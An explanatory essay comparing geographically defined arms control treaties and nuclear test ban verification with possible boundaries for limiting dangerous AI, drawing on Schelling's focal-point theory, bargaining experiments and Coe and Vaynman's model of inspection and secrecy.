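# Arms control by place, and whether AI has a comparable boundary

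## The four accords and the question they raise for AI

Between 1959 and 1971 the United States, the Soviet Union and other governments concluded four arms control agreements that apply inside a named area or environment. They cover Antarctica; nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, outer space and the sea; the military use of outer space; and the ocean floor. Musto (2019), in *Antarctic Arms Control at 60*, recalls that diplomats and journalists credited the Antarctic agreement with opening an era of "geographic arms control". Such an accord is place-defined, meaning that its scope (the acts, objects, amounts or places its rule covers) ends at a line on a map or at the edge of an environment. Other arms agreements limit a weapon wherever it is.

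Artificial intelligence (AI) is not confined to a region such as a continent or the ocean floor, so an agreement to limit its most dangerous forms would need some other boundary. The candidates are the buildings that house the computers, the amount of computation that goes into a system, what the system can do, and how people use it. Whether any of these could work as well as a line of latitude depends on why the four accords took the form they did.

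| Accord | Place | What it bans | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | The area south of 60° South, ice shelves included | Military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests; nuclear explosions; dumping of radioactive waste | Observers from the twelve founding states and from later members with substantial research there |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | The atmosphere, outer space, under water | Nuclear explosions | Nobody named in the text |
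| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Orbit and the rest of outer space, the Moon and other celestial bodies | Nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction; on celestial bodies also bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests | On celestial bodies, representatives of other parties; in orbit, nobody named |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | The ocean floor and its subsoil, beyond twelve miles from the coast | Nuclear weapons, other weapons of mass destruction, and facilities built for them | Any party, by observation |

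The four accords differ in how much they prohibit. Antarctica is demilitarised, or closed to all military activity, though Article I in the United Nations' text of *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) allows soldiers and military equipment there for research. The space treaty reuses much of that wording for the Moon. In orbit, NTI's text of the *Outer Space Treaty* (1967) bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* points out that a ballistic missile with a nuclear warhead may still pass through space on its way to a target. The seabed is denuclearised, which means closed to nuclear weapons (and here to other weapons of mass destruction) but open to other military equipment. The test ban forbids nuclear explosions rather than closing any place to weapons. Article I in the Centre for International Law's text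 of the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963) extends the ban to explosions in any other environment, including underground, if they send radioactive debris across the testing country's border.

### Inspectors and satellites

The accords differ even more in how states check them. On-site inspection, a visit by foreign or international inspectors, is about as strong in Antarctica as a treaty could make it. Observers may go anywhere at any time, enter every station, and board ships and aircraft where they load or unload. The United States wanted the same for the Moon, but in Musto's account the Soviet Union successfully argued that safety required reciprocal visits with prior approval. Under Article XII, visitors must therefore give reasonable advance notice. No article gives anyone the right to look inside a satellite in orbit. The Arms Control Association's *Outer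 Space Treaty* summary lists no compliance measures, which is correct for orbit but understates what the treaty provides for the Moon.

Where inspectors cannot go, states rely on national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and other remote monitoring, used without the other side's help. The phrase first appeared in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, according to *Technology and politics*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Neither that treaty nor its immediate successors defined it. The United States did not want to discuss its more sensitive systems with the Soviet Union, and an incomplete list might have left the missing systems without the protection the clause was meant to give. In the interim agreement on offensive missiles that the two countries signed the same year, which The Aerospace Corporation (2021) reprints,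 each side promises not to interfere with the other's national technical means or impede them by deliberate concealment.

The United States and the Soviet Union had long been deadlocked over inspection. Perry (1977), in *The Faces of Verification*, describes how from 1946 to 1970 the United States insisted on some form of on-site inspection, and the Soviet Union usually answered that inspection before general disarmament was an excuse for espionage. Satellites offered a way to monitor compliance without on-site inspection. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* describes an early example, Vela, a series of US Air Force satellites that could detect the flash of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere or in space. The United States used them to monitor Soviet conduct under the 1963 ban. Under Article III in NTI's text of the *Seabed Treaty* (1971), a state first observes with its own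 means and consults the other side if it has reasonable doubts. If the doubts persist, it seeks agreed further procedures such as inspection, and it may finally go to the UN Security Council.

### Easy to name, easy to watch

The common explanation of these accords is that defining them by place made their scope obvious and violations observable. Everybody knows where Antarctica is, and a military base there would be hard to hide. These are separate claims, though, because violations of a clear boundary can still be hard to detect.

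American officials ran into this problem in October 1969, as they prepared for strategic arms talks with Moscow. They considered banning tests of missiles that release several independently aimed warheads, and one version of the ban prohibited releasing multiple objects in space. But American reconnaissance satellites also released multiple objects, because they returned film to Earth in capsules, and the forthcoming HEXAGON satellite would carry four capsules. A lawful film drop would have looked like a weapons test, which arms controllers call a false alarm. The Space Review describes how Colonel Lew Allen of the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency in charge of the satellites, considered everything an outsider could measure: time and place of release, drag, weight, and propulsion. None of these distinguished capsules from warheads well enough to make a ban verifiable. The same officials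 wanted to control throw-weight, the load a missile can carry, but had no indication of how to verify that either.

An act can also be known while it remains unclear whether it broke a rule. Missiles under test radio their performance data to the ground. SALT II, a US-Soviet treaty that the United States never ratified, came with an understanding that a party could encrypt those signals except where encryption impeded verification. Reports of Soviet encryption increased from 1977, so the practice was known. Whether it broke the rule was much harder to settle because, as SIPRI observed, the understanding gave only a poorly defined criterion for acceptable encryption.

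The common explanation also has a rival. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, reviews attempts at arms control since antiquity. It concludes that bans on carrying war into new domains succeeded only when putting weapons there had low military value and there was a clear focal point, meaning an outcome that parties converge on because it stands out and each expects the other to notice it. If low military value was the main reason the bans held, the clear boundary merely helped, and an equally clear boundary around something that states badly want would not hold. The test ban fits that view poorly, because both superpowers had been regularly exploding bombs in the atmosphere.

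### Five ways to define scope

Place, as in the Seabed Treaty, is one of five things on which negotiators have based arms control rules. The 1997 landmine ban is based on kind of object, and forbids antipersonnel mines everywhere. New START was based on quantity, and let the United States and Russia each build the weapons it covered only up to a set number. SALT II's limit on throw-weight was based on capability, meaning what a missile could do. The 1907 Hague Convention was based on use, and let states own aircraft but forbade them to bomb "undefended" cities.

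Actual agreements mix these kinds of rules. The Antarctic Treaty's rule about place contains a rule about use, without which the military transport planes that scientists rely on would be illegal. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite the protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits the employment of lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently. The protocol defines the object by its purpose and sets no limit on the laser's power.

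The record of the five is uneven. CNAS found that outright bans on a weapon did better than rules that allowed it in some circumstances, and that rules on use in wartime did especially badly. Britain and Germany both began the Second World War by sparing each other's cities. After German bombers strayed off course and hit central London in August 1940, Britain bombed Berlin and the restraint ended. Agreements can work without being simple, though. The landmine ban looks simple because its drafters put the complications into the definitions, and the US-Soviet missile treaties had intricate rules throughout. That intricacy was probably manageable because the treaties needed only two parties and applied in peacetime.

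### Four tests for a line

Any proposed limit, on ice or in a computer hall, has to face the same questions:

1. Can both sides state the line in the same words?
2. Can one side see a crossing without intrusive access?
3. Does the line keep its meaning as technology changes?
4. What do states give up by accepting it?

"Sixty degrees South" is a very clear way to word a boundary, though countries still have to do some bargaining over where to draw a line on a map. The American draft of the Seabed Treaty started at three miles from the coast and the Soviet draft at twelve, according to the Arms Control Association. Once the parties had agreed on twelve, there was much less left to interpret. "AI" is a less clear term. CNAS remarks that "no AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas" because people can disagree about whether a given program counts as AI.

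The question about access includes the word "intrusive" because an inspector who can confirm that a rival is complying may also learn where the rival is weak. Lamberth and Scharre take this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, and it explains why a state might refuse an inspection even when it is complying.

Poison gas is the standard warning about how change can make an arms control agreement outdated. Before the First World War, states had outlawed gas only when it came from projectiles. At Ypres, the German army released chlorine from canisters, which the wording technically allowed. A ban that covers a continent is less likely to become outdated in this way, although people may find new uses for the continent.

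The last question tests the rival explanation, that states accepted the limits because they gave up little. In the seabed talks, the Soviet Union proposed complete demilitarisation, and the United States refused because submarine systems were vital to its defence. Both could accept a ban on something neither much needed. If a proposed AI limit passes the other tests but asks states to give up a decisive advantage, it has not been shown to resemble the Seabed Treaty.

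### What AI consists of

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. A computer combines them with an input, such as a question, to produce an output, such as an answer. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means running it on enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. This takes thousands of specialised chips, often graphics processing units (GPUs), running for weeks at a time in data centres, the buildings that house, power and cool them. Using the trained model is called inference, and a single use takes far less computation than training.

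Training compute is the total computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. For example, a developer might have 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and get 40 per cent of that speed in practice. Together the chips would perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the run would use roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Half the chips running for twice as long would give the same total. A compute threshold is a rule that applies above a certain number of FLOP, so it is a limit by quantity. An observer who knew how many chips a building held would still have to find out how long they ran and what they were used for.

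Training produces a file of weights, and anyone who obtains it can copy it, run it on much less powerful hardware, and adapt it with a little further training. Lamberth and Scharre mention LLaMA, a language model whose weights leaked onto the web forum 4chan despite Meta's attempts to restrict access. They conclude that chips are a good point of control during training and a much weaker one afterwards. Training also takes less computation over time. The amount needed for a given level of performance on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that pace, a developer could match an old result three years later with a sixteenth of the computation, so models trained below a fixed FLOP threshold would gradually gain the abilities it was meant to cover.

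A weapon's software isn't visible from the outside. A "smart" bomb can look just like a "dumb" one, and a state could pass inspection with one program and install another the next day.

### Why a narrow agreement needs an edge

A narrow AI agreement would cover only systems that pose catastrophic risks, such as those that give serious help with biological or large-scale cyber attacks, and leave ordinary AI alone. A broad agreement is hopeless. CNAS compares a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century states giving up industrialisation, when the most they managed was to restrict particular products of it. The ban on blinding lasers has lasted partly because armies gave up so little and could keep lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily.

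The place-defined accords were also narrow, partly because of geography. The Eisenhower administration did not want to accept terms in Antarctica that it might oppose elsewhere, and according to Musto, it liked that rules for such an isolated continent seemed unlikely to influence the wider disarmament talks. The Antarctic Treaty kept weapons out of Antarctica but left rights on the high seas untouched, so nuclear-armed ships may cross the Southern Ocean.

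AI's dangerous capabilities are mixed in with its useful ones. Lamberth and Scharre note that large general-purpose models have, by default, some capability to help people launch cyber, chemical or biological attacks. A defence ministry may be worried about the same weights that help a student with chemistry homework. A rule that targets the danger precisely would require someone to examine the model, while a rule that targets something visible would need a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the rule is meant to control.

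There is good precedent for proxies. Several Cold War treaties limited or banned whole classes of missile, including conventional ones, because a rule confined to nuclear-armed missiles would have been harder to verify. A proxy for AI would overreach in a similar way by restricting some civilian computing, and it would restrict more as negotiators widened it to make it easier to observe. The best argument that the overreach could stay small is that the largest training runs are expensive. Lamberth and Scharre found that this expense was concentrating frontier work in a handful of rich companies, so a high enough threshold would affect almost no one else. This argument holds only while the dangerous systems are also the expensive ones.

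## Why a place makes a clear limit: theory and laboratory tests

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling worked out the best-known theory of why some limits are easier to settle on than others. He asked how enemies keep a war limited when they cannot or will not negotiate. They do it through what he called tacit bargaining, which is bargaining with incomplete communication or none. Each side would like limits that favour it, but both would rather have some limit than none, so each has to guess which limit the other will observe.

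### Guessing the same thing

Schelling began with people who want the same outcome, such as a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store without having arranged where to meet. They can't work out where to go by logic alone, because each is trying to go where the other will go. They need a focal point, such as the lost-and-found desk. A focal point has to be unique as well as conspicuous, so a store with three of those desks would leave them with the same problem. When Schelling gave people a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads picked four different ones.

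He tried puzzles like this on a sample he admitted was unscientific and reported the counts in footnotes. In some of the puzzles, the players' interests conflicted.

| Task | Do interests conflict? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two players name heads or tails and win if they match | No | 36 said heads, 6 tails |
| Players tick one of sixteen squares and win if they match | No | 24 of 41 ticked the upper left corner |
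| Two parachutists pick a meeting place on a map | No | 7 of 8 went to the bridge |
| Matching on heads pays A $3 and B $2; matching on tails pays the reverse | Yes | 16 of 22 As and 15 of 22 Bs said heads |
| Players A, B and C must all write the three letters in the same order, and the one whose letter comes first earns most | Yes | 9 of 12 As, 10 of 12 Bs and 14 of 16 Cs wrote A, B, C |
| Two commanders each draw the line their troops will occupy | Yes | 14 of 22 on one side followed the river, and a similar share on the other |

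People often gave up a small advantage to avoid getting nothing. Most of the Bs said heads because they expected the As to say it, although tails would have paid the Bs more. Unequal prizes still made matching less likely. Two people drawn at random from the sample would have matched about 75 per cent of the time with equal prizes and 58 per cent with unequal ones, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Schelling thought 58 per cent was "substantially better" than chance, which seems to overstate the difference. Alphabetical order was a stronger cue. About 55 per cent of trios would have agreed on A, B, C, whereas random lists would have matched once in 36 tries.

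The commanders' puzzle is the closest to arms control. Each commander wanted as much land as possible, but the troops would fight if the two lines overlapped, and would end up fighting over any gap between them. The map had several roads and only one river. Among the players who avoided the river, only one of the 56 possible pairings across the two sides produced a match.

### Rivers, borders and "no gas"

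Schelling thought limits in real wars had arisen in much the same way. In Korea, the Yalu River marked the northern border, and the United States did not bomb beyond it. The 38th parallel became a natural place for a stalemate. In the Formosa Strait, the water's edge separated the two Chinese governments, and he doubted that any line across the island would have been stable.

Such a line is useful because when one side stops there, the other can infer that it intends to go no further. An army that retreats to a river can expect its enemy to believe that it will now stand and fight. If it retreats half a mile past the river, the enemy has little reason to think it won't retreat another half mile. Bargaining over shares works the same way. A negotiator who comes down from 60 per cent to 50 can credibly refuse to go lower, while one who comes down to 49 looks as if he will keep conceding.

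Most quantities have no obvious stopping place. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), Schelling imagined a war in which each side could use ten nuclear weapons. The two sides would have to settle why the limit was ten rather than eleven or a hundred and, if the weapons were only for use against troops in the field, how close to a village one could fall. "No nuclear weapons" avoids these questions, as does "no gas", the limit that held in the Second World War. The two sides might have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning, and some of those rules might have been more even-handed, but each side could only guess which rule the other had in mind. "No gas" is an all-or-none limit, which forbids every use, so nobody has to agree on an amount. A compute threshold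 for AI would be a "some" rule, since it allows training up to a set amount of compute.

Place is only one of the ways a limit can stand out. A limit can also depend on the kind of weapon, as with gas and nuclear weapons, or on the kind of help a country gives. Schelling's example of the latter was Indochina, where the United States sent equipment to the French but not soldiers, and everyone could see the difference.

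Schelling did not think a limit needed a basis in physics or law. He expected the distinction between small nuclear weapons and other artillery to matter even though they had become technically much alike, because there was a tradition of not using the nuclear ones. He suggested that a government wanting more freedom to use nuclear weapons could start to weaken this tradition by moving earth with nuclear explosives in development projects, and he thought a single use in a limited war might discredit the limit for good. Rivers and continents are harder to argue away, which gives places some advantage over kinds of weapon as limits. Geographic limits can still be broken, as when North Korean troops crossed the 38th parallel in June 1950 and United Nations troops crossed it in the other direction that autumn.

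A conspicuous limit may also be unfair. Schelling accepted that the only solution both sides can recognise may favour one of them, or cause both needless trouble. In one version of the parachute puzzle, A knew where B had landed, but B did not know where A was. Most of the Bs stayed put, and nearly all the As walked the whole way to meet them.

### When the parties can talk

The diplomats who wrote the four accords could talk to each other for as long as they liked, but Schelling's reasoning may still apply to them. He noticed that people settle on conspicuous outcomes even when they can talk. Governments considered many formulas for contributions to UNRRA, the relief agency that the Allies set up during the Second World War, and chose a flat one per cent of gross national product. Several Middle Eastern oil-royalty agreements converged on 50–50 within a few years of the war. Schelling knew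 that such cases have other explanations. The United States had wanted the one per cent formula, and people may split things equally because it seems fair.

He also had a logical argument. Suppose two people may divide $100 if they agree on the shares by midnight. Whatever they say before then, each has a last moment to change an offer, and neither can see the other's final offer before making their own. The talks therefore end in a round without communication, and both players know this from the start. If one division is the obvious choice for that round, either player can get it by refusing everything else until then. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, a survey of later experiments, classes this argument as backward induction (reasoning from the last move to the first) and notes that it applies to games with a deadline set in advance.

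An all-or-none rule matters most when the parties can't discuss details. Treaty negotiators usually have time to do so. Schelling himself wrote, in a passage that Isegoria reproduces, that negotiators with ample time and lawyers could have put a line across Korea almost anywhere. Negotiators can also agree on amounts. New START set numbers that had no special prominence, and the United States and Russia could work with them because they had written down what counted. In a written treaty, an all-or-none rule is more of a convenience, because it leaves fewer definitions to write and later argue about.

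### Conflict and location in the laboratory

Economists have since tested these ideas on people playing for real money. The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) describes an early experiment by the economist Robert Sugden and colleagues, who asked people to name a year or a city in England. People who only had to give the first answer that came to mind often chose their birth year or home town, but those who would earn money by matching a stranger mostly chose 1990, then the current year, and London. They were evidently working out what somebody else would say, as Schelling had supposed.

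Conflict of interest was a bigger problem than he had suggested. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, had pairs of players choose between labels, one of which stood out. When the payoffs were equal, players often matched. When the payoffs were even very slightly unequal, so that each player did better from a different match, the labels lost much of their effect and many pairs failed to match, even though the players' interests differed far less than states' interests do.

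Isoni's *The pizza night game* separates two possible causes that usually occur together, unequal earnings and players preferring different outcomes. Unequal earnings did not stop people from using the labels. The main barrier was conflict over which outcome to choose. If this carries over to states, a rule can burden one state more than another and still be a focal point, but it will be harder to establish as one if each state prefers a different rule.

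Other experiments used location as the cue. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013), each player had to propose, without talking, which of a set of valuable objects to take. The cues connected particular objects with particular players but did not change what anyone could earn. They still worked as powerful focal points and reduced the money players lost through conflicting claims.

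The same economists, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, let players negotiate in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (2014). They placed two players on opposite sides of an on-screen board, with discs worth money between them. The players had 90 seconds to claim discs, and either could give up a claim if both wanted the same disc. If both still claimed any one disc when the time ran out, neither earned anything. In many matches, both players held out for the most valuable disc until one gave way just before the end. In one game, where the layout suggested a division in favour of the left-hand player, that player earned about 10 per cent more on average over 72 matches, according to the American Economic Association.

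This effect is modest, and fairness often mattered more. Players tended to agree on divisions that wasted nothing and were as equal as possible, even when the position of the discs suggested a different division. A line on a map is therefore more likely to decide between two roughly fair options than to make an unequal one acceptable.

What each side knows about the other may also matter. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) told players only their own payoffs. Players acted on this information even though it could not help them coordinate, and the cues had little effect on whether they succeeded. Governments are often in a similar position, because they know what they would lose under a limit but can only estimate what a rival would lose. In a later experiment, reported in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed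 experimental bargaining games* (Isoni and Sugden, 2025), players again claimed near discs more often than far ones, though some players favoured by the layout did not take the advantage.

Experiments with students playing for a few dollars can show that location changes behaviour, because the experimenter can move the discs and leave everything else alone. Nobody can do that with a treaty. We can learn little about states from the size of the effect, because governments have far more at stake, they take years instead of 90 seconds, and generals and legislatures have a say. Higher stakes might make governments more anxious to avoid a clash or more determined to hold out, and these games can't show which. The experimenter also enforces the result, so no player can agree to a division and then secretly take another disc. Arms controllers worry mostly about that kind of cheating.

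### What inspectors learn along the way

An arms race costs both sides money, and in principle they could agree on the same balance of power and save the money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why states seldom do this, because a state that isn't cheating could let inspectors in and prove it. They argue that states hold back because inspectors would see other things as well.

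In their model, one state could arm and the other watches. (They report similar results when both can arm.) The state that could arm chooses whether to stay closed, which leaves the watcher with spies and satellites, or to open up. It also chooses whether to invest secretly in weapons. The investment costs k and has a probability λ of succeeding in any one period. The watcher detects an investment that has not yet succeeded with probability τ, which is higher if the state is open. If the watcher finds out, the deal ends, and the watcher may respond with sanctions, an arms build-up of its own or war. When the state stays closed, a deal can hold if

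δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is what the two sides together save by having a deal, and so the most the watcher can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and δ is the weight both sides give to the future. The left-hand side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because the weapons appear or because the watcher discovers the programme first. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.

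In an invented example, S is 4, G is 20, k is 0.2 and δ is 1, so there is no discounting. If a secret programme has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the watcher needs at least a 39 per cent chance of detecting it. That minimum rises to 94 per cent if the chance of success is 20 per cent. The watcher therefore needs nearly perfect monitoring for a weapon that a state can build quickly, even if that weapon is no more powerful than one that takes years.

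A state that opens itself to inspection makes cheating easier to detect, but it may also expose its weaknesses. If inspection reveals too much, the other side would rather attack or arm against those weaknesses than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call the need for enough detection the transparency requirement, and the need to limit what inspection reveals the security requirement. A deal is possible only if some level of openness meets both. If inspectors learned only whether the state was complying, such a level would always exist, however strong the temptation to cheat.

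The conflict between the two requirements depends on what else is at the site. To check a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for bombs, inspectors would visit a few large plants. To check a ban on turning that material into bombs, they would have to visit many military bases, because the work is small and quick and can look like tests of conventional explosives. Those bases are full of other secrets. An empty place eases the conflict because it holds few secrets. Inspectors could search every room of a remote research hut without learning military information that would help defeat the country that built it.

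### Palaces, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on three sets of negotiations. In one, after the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing the inspections that could have shown this. Inspectors needed to see the presidential palaces because they were big enough to hide weapons work. But Saddam Hussein lived in them, the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that hid the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. The palaces were among the hardest places to inspect, even though their walls and guarded gates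 gave them about as clear a boundary as any place could have.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open where spies could see it, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. But civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers, and reliable checks would have meant letting foreigners in. Britain refused, largely because inspectors would have found out how little it had in store, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The naval treaties applied to ships in every ocean, which suggests that a limit can work without a boundary of place if it covers objects too large to hide and too slow to build in a hurry.

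Both satellite monitoring and on-site inspection changed over the course of the superpowers' arms talks. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, by which time satellites could do most of the checking. Satellites were less useful for monitoring intermediate-range missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of these missiles anywhere and at any time, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. It later proposed access to a single production site, where a sensor could detect banned missiles as they left without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty followed in 1987.

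By Coe and Vaynman's count, the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but they chose the settings themselves. The British and Iraqi evidence is the most convincing because it comes from private discussions, in which officials did not need a respectable excuse for refusing inspection. The missile case is harder to interpret. Soviet leaders saw little risk in inspection only after they came to believe that their generals opposed it mainly to hide waste and incompetence. But the leadership had changed between the two rounds of talks, and leaders who want a treaty may find it easier to believe that inspections are safe.

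### False alarms and empty places

In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring can miss a violation but never produces a false alarm. They add in a note that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that complied might be punished anyway.

The following example is only illustrative. Suppose that a rival violates an agreement in 5 per cent of the cases that a government monitors, and that its sensors give a signal in 80 per cent of those violations. Let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of lawful cases that also produce a signal. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a signal means a violation is

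(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × f)

| Out of 1,000 cases | Empty place (f = 0.1%) | Busy place (f = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 50 | 50 |
| Violations that produce a signal | 40 | 40 |
| Lawful cases that produce a signal | about 1 | 190 |
| Chance that a signal means a violation | about 98% | about 17% |

The sensors detect cheating equally well in both columns. The columns differ only because of lawful activity that resembles the banned act. In the busy place, about five signals in six are false alarms, and a government that followed up every signal would make 230 inspections to find 40 violations. The other 190 inspections would be at sites where the rival had done nothing wrong but might have a good deal to hide. Frequent false alarms therefore increase the demand for the kind of inspection that states are most likely to refuse.

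Drawing a line around the busy place would not change any of these figures. A limit based on place helps when nothing lawful there looks like what the agreement bans. The American film capsules of 1969 were lawful but looked like what the agreement banned, and their being in space did not help. The location of the line therefore matters less than whether observers can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones (its distinguishability) and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it (its integration).

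Negotiators can also make a place emptier by banning lawful activity that could be mistaken for a violation. Coe and Vaynman suggest that the interwar powers could have dealt with mechanised armies by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, so that nobody would have had to tell military lorries from civilian ones. The economic cost made this absurd, but an equally broad ban costs very little in a place where hardly anyone has a use for a lorry. It also removes most causes of false alarms, as long as people don't later find a valuable lawful use for the place.

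## Nuclear test bans: a limit by environment and a limit by yield

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their underground tests to 150 kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.) The first treaty limits testing by environment and the second by yield. The treaties make a natural comparison because the two superpowers accepted both limits on the same activity. The comparison is imperfect because the 1963 treaty had already banned the tests that were easy to monitor, leaving only the hard ones.

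### What the instruments could reach

In *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents, Burr and Montford (2003) count 231 atmospheric tests by the three powers between 1953 and 1958. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could monitor a complete ban. They studied four methods: sampling the air for radioactive particles, listening for pressure waves, recording tremors in the ground, and picking up electromagnetic signals. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

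Underground tests were hard to monitor because small earthquakes looked much like small nuclear explosions on a seismograph and could cause false alarms. After a series of American underground tests in late 1958, Air Force analysts decided that the Soviet Union had far more small earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had allowed for. They were wrong, but their work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years. Using their figures, Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told him in July 1959 that the United States would have to inspect about 1,715 Soviet tremors a year to have a real chance of catching a series of tests below five kilotons.

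A country might also cheat by muffling the explosion. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavity would shake the surrounding rock much less, an effect called decoupling. In theory, this could weaken the signal by a factor of 200, so that a 100-kiloton test would look like one of half a kiloton. A ten-kiloton bomb would need a cavity of about a million cubic metres. The physicist Robert Bacher, who reviewed the idea for the government, doubted that it was practical but reported that the theory had survived severe scrutiny. Eisenhower concluded that controlling underground tests appeared impossible.

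Eisenhower (1959), in his April *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev*, had already proposed starting with a ban on tests in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres, because it would not need the automatic on-site inspection that had become the main obstacle. Fifty kilometres was the height for which the Geneva scientists had agreed on controls. Herter, his acting secretary of state, reminded him that month in *Memorandum From Herter to Eisenhower* that he had approved this idea as a fallback. Eisenhower (1959), in a second *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* that May, offered to extend the ban as high as effective controls could reach.

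Later Western offers followed the same reasoning. When the Soviet Union broke a three-year pause in testing in September 1961, Kennedy offered to stop atmospheric tests at once and rely on existing means of detection (*Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan Proposing a Three-Power Agreement*, 1961). In August 1962 the American and British governments proposed two draft treaties, one banning all tests and the other exempting those underground. Kennedy said that the partial ban, unlike the complete one, "can be effectively verified without on-site inspections" (*Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan on Nuclear Testing*, 1962).

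Concern about fallout was another reason for choosing the atmosphere. The first stated aim of the 1961 offer was protection from fallout, and governments everywhere were under public pressure about it. This concern is hard to separate from ease of monitoring, because the debris that harms people downwind is also the evidence that aircraft collect on their filters. A well-sealed underground test does not release that debris. John McCone, who ran the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed a ban confined to the atmosphere in January 1959 because he worried about the American nuclear position and wanted underground testing to continue while the verification problems remained unsolved.

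Easy monitoring was not enough to produce a treaty. Khrushchev could have had an atmospheric ban in 1959, but he insisted on a complete ban. In November 1961 his government proposed banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, with an indefinite pause on underground tests, but the West would not accept a pause it could not verify.

### Three inspections or seven

The argument over a complete ban came down to how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. In 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections, and the United States and Britain wanted 20. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer late in 1961, then offered two or three at the end of 1962. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet minister that Washington would settle for two to four. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*,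 replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation, December 28, between Dobrynin and Harriman* records that in December 1962 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that only the number remained in dispute.

By April 1963 the West had lowered its demand to seven inspections a year. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963) contains a joint letter in which Kennedy and Macmillan suggested a quota covering several years, so that inspectors could make more visits in a year when they needed them. A newspaper report from that month, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the offer at 30 visits over seven years, or a little over four a year. Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiator to accept five a year, but Khrushchev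 told the British ambassador that he would not add even one to his own offer.

A rough calculation shows why a complete ban could fail over four visits a year. The Americans arrived at 20 inspections by proposing to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors above a certain size, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. The calculation assumes that ten of the 100 were secret tests, that inspectors chose sites at random, and that they always recognised a test when they got there.

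| Inspections a year | Chance of finding at least one test among 100 unidentified tremors | Chance if there are only 50 unidentified tremors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 50% |
| 7 | 53% | 81% |
| 20 | 90% | More than 99% |

The last column is relevant because an American research programme found in 1962 that Soviet territory had fewer tremors that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than officials had feared. With half as many such tremors, three inspections would have worked about as well as seven with the original number. The table also overstates how well inspection would work. Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, wrote in 1959 that an inspection had only a very small chance of success, since inspectors would have to find a sealed hole in a wide area.

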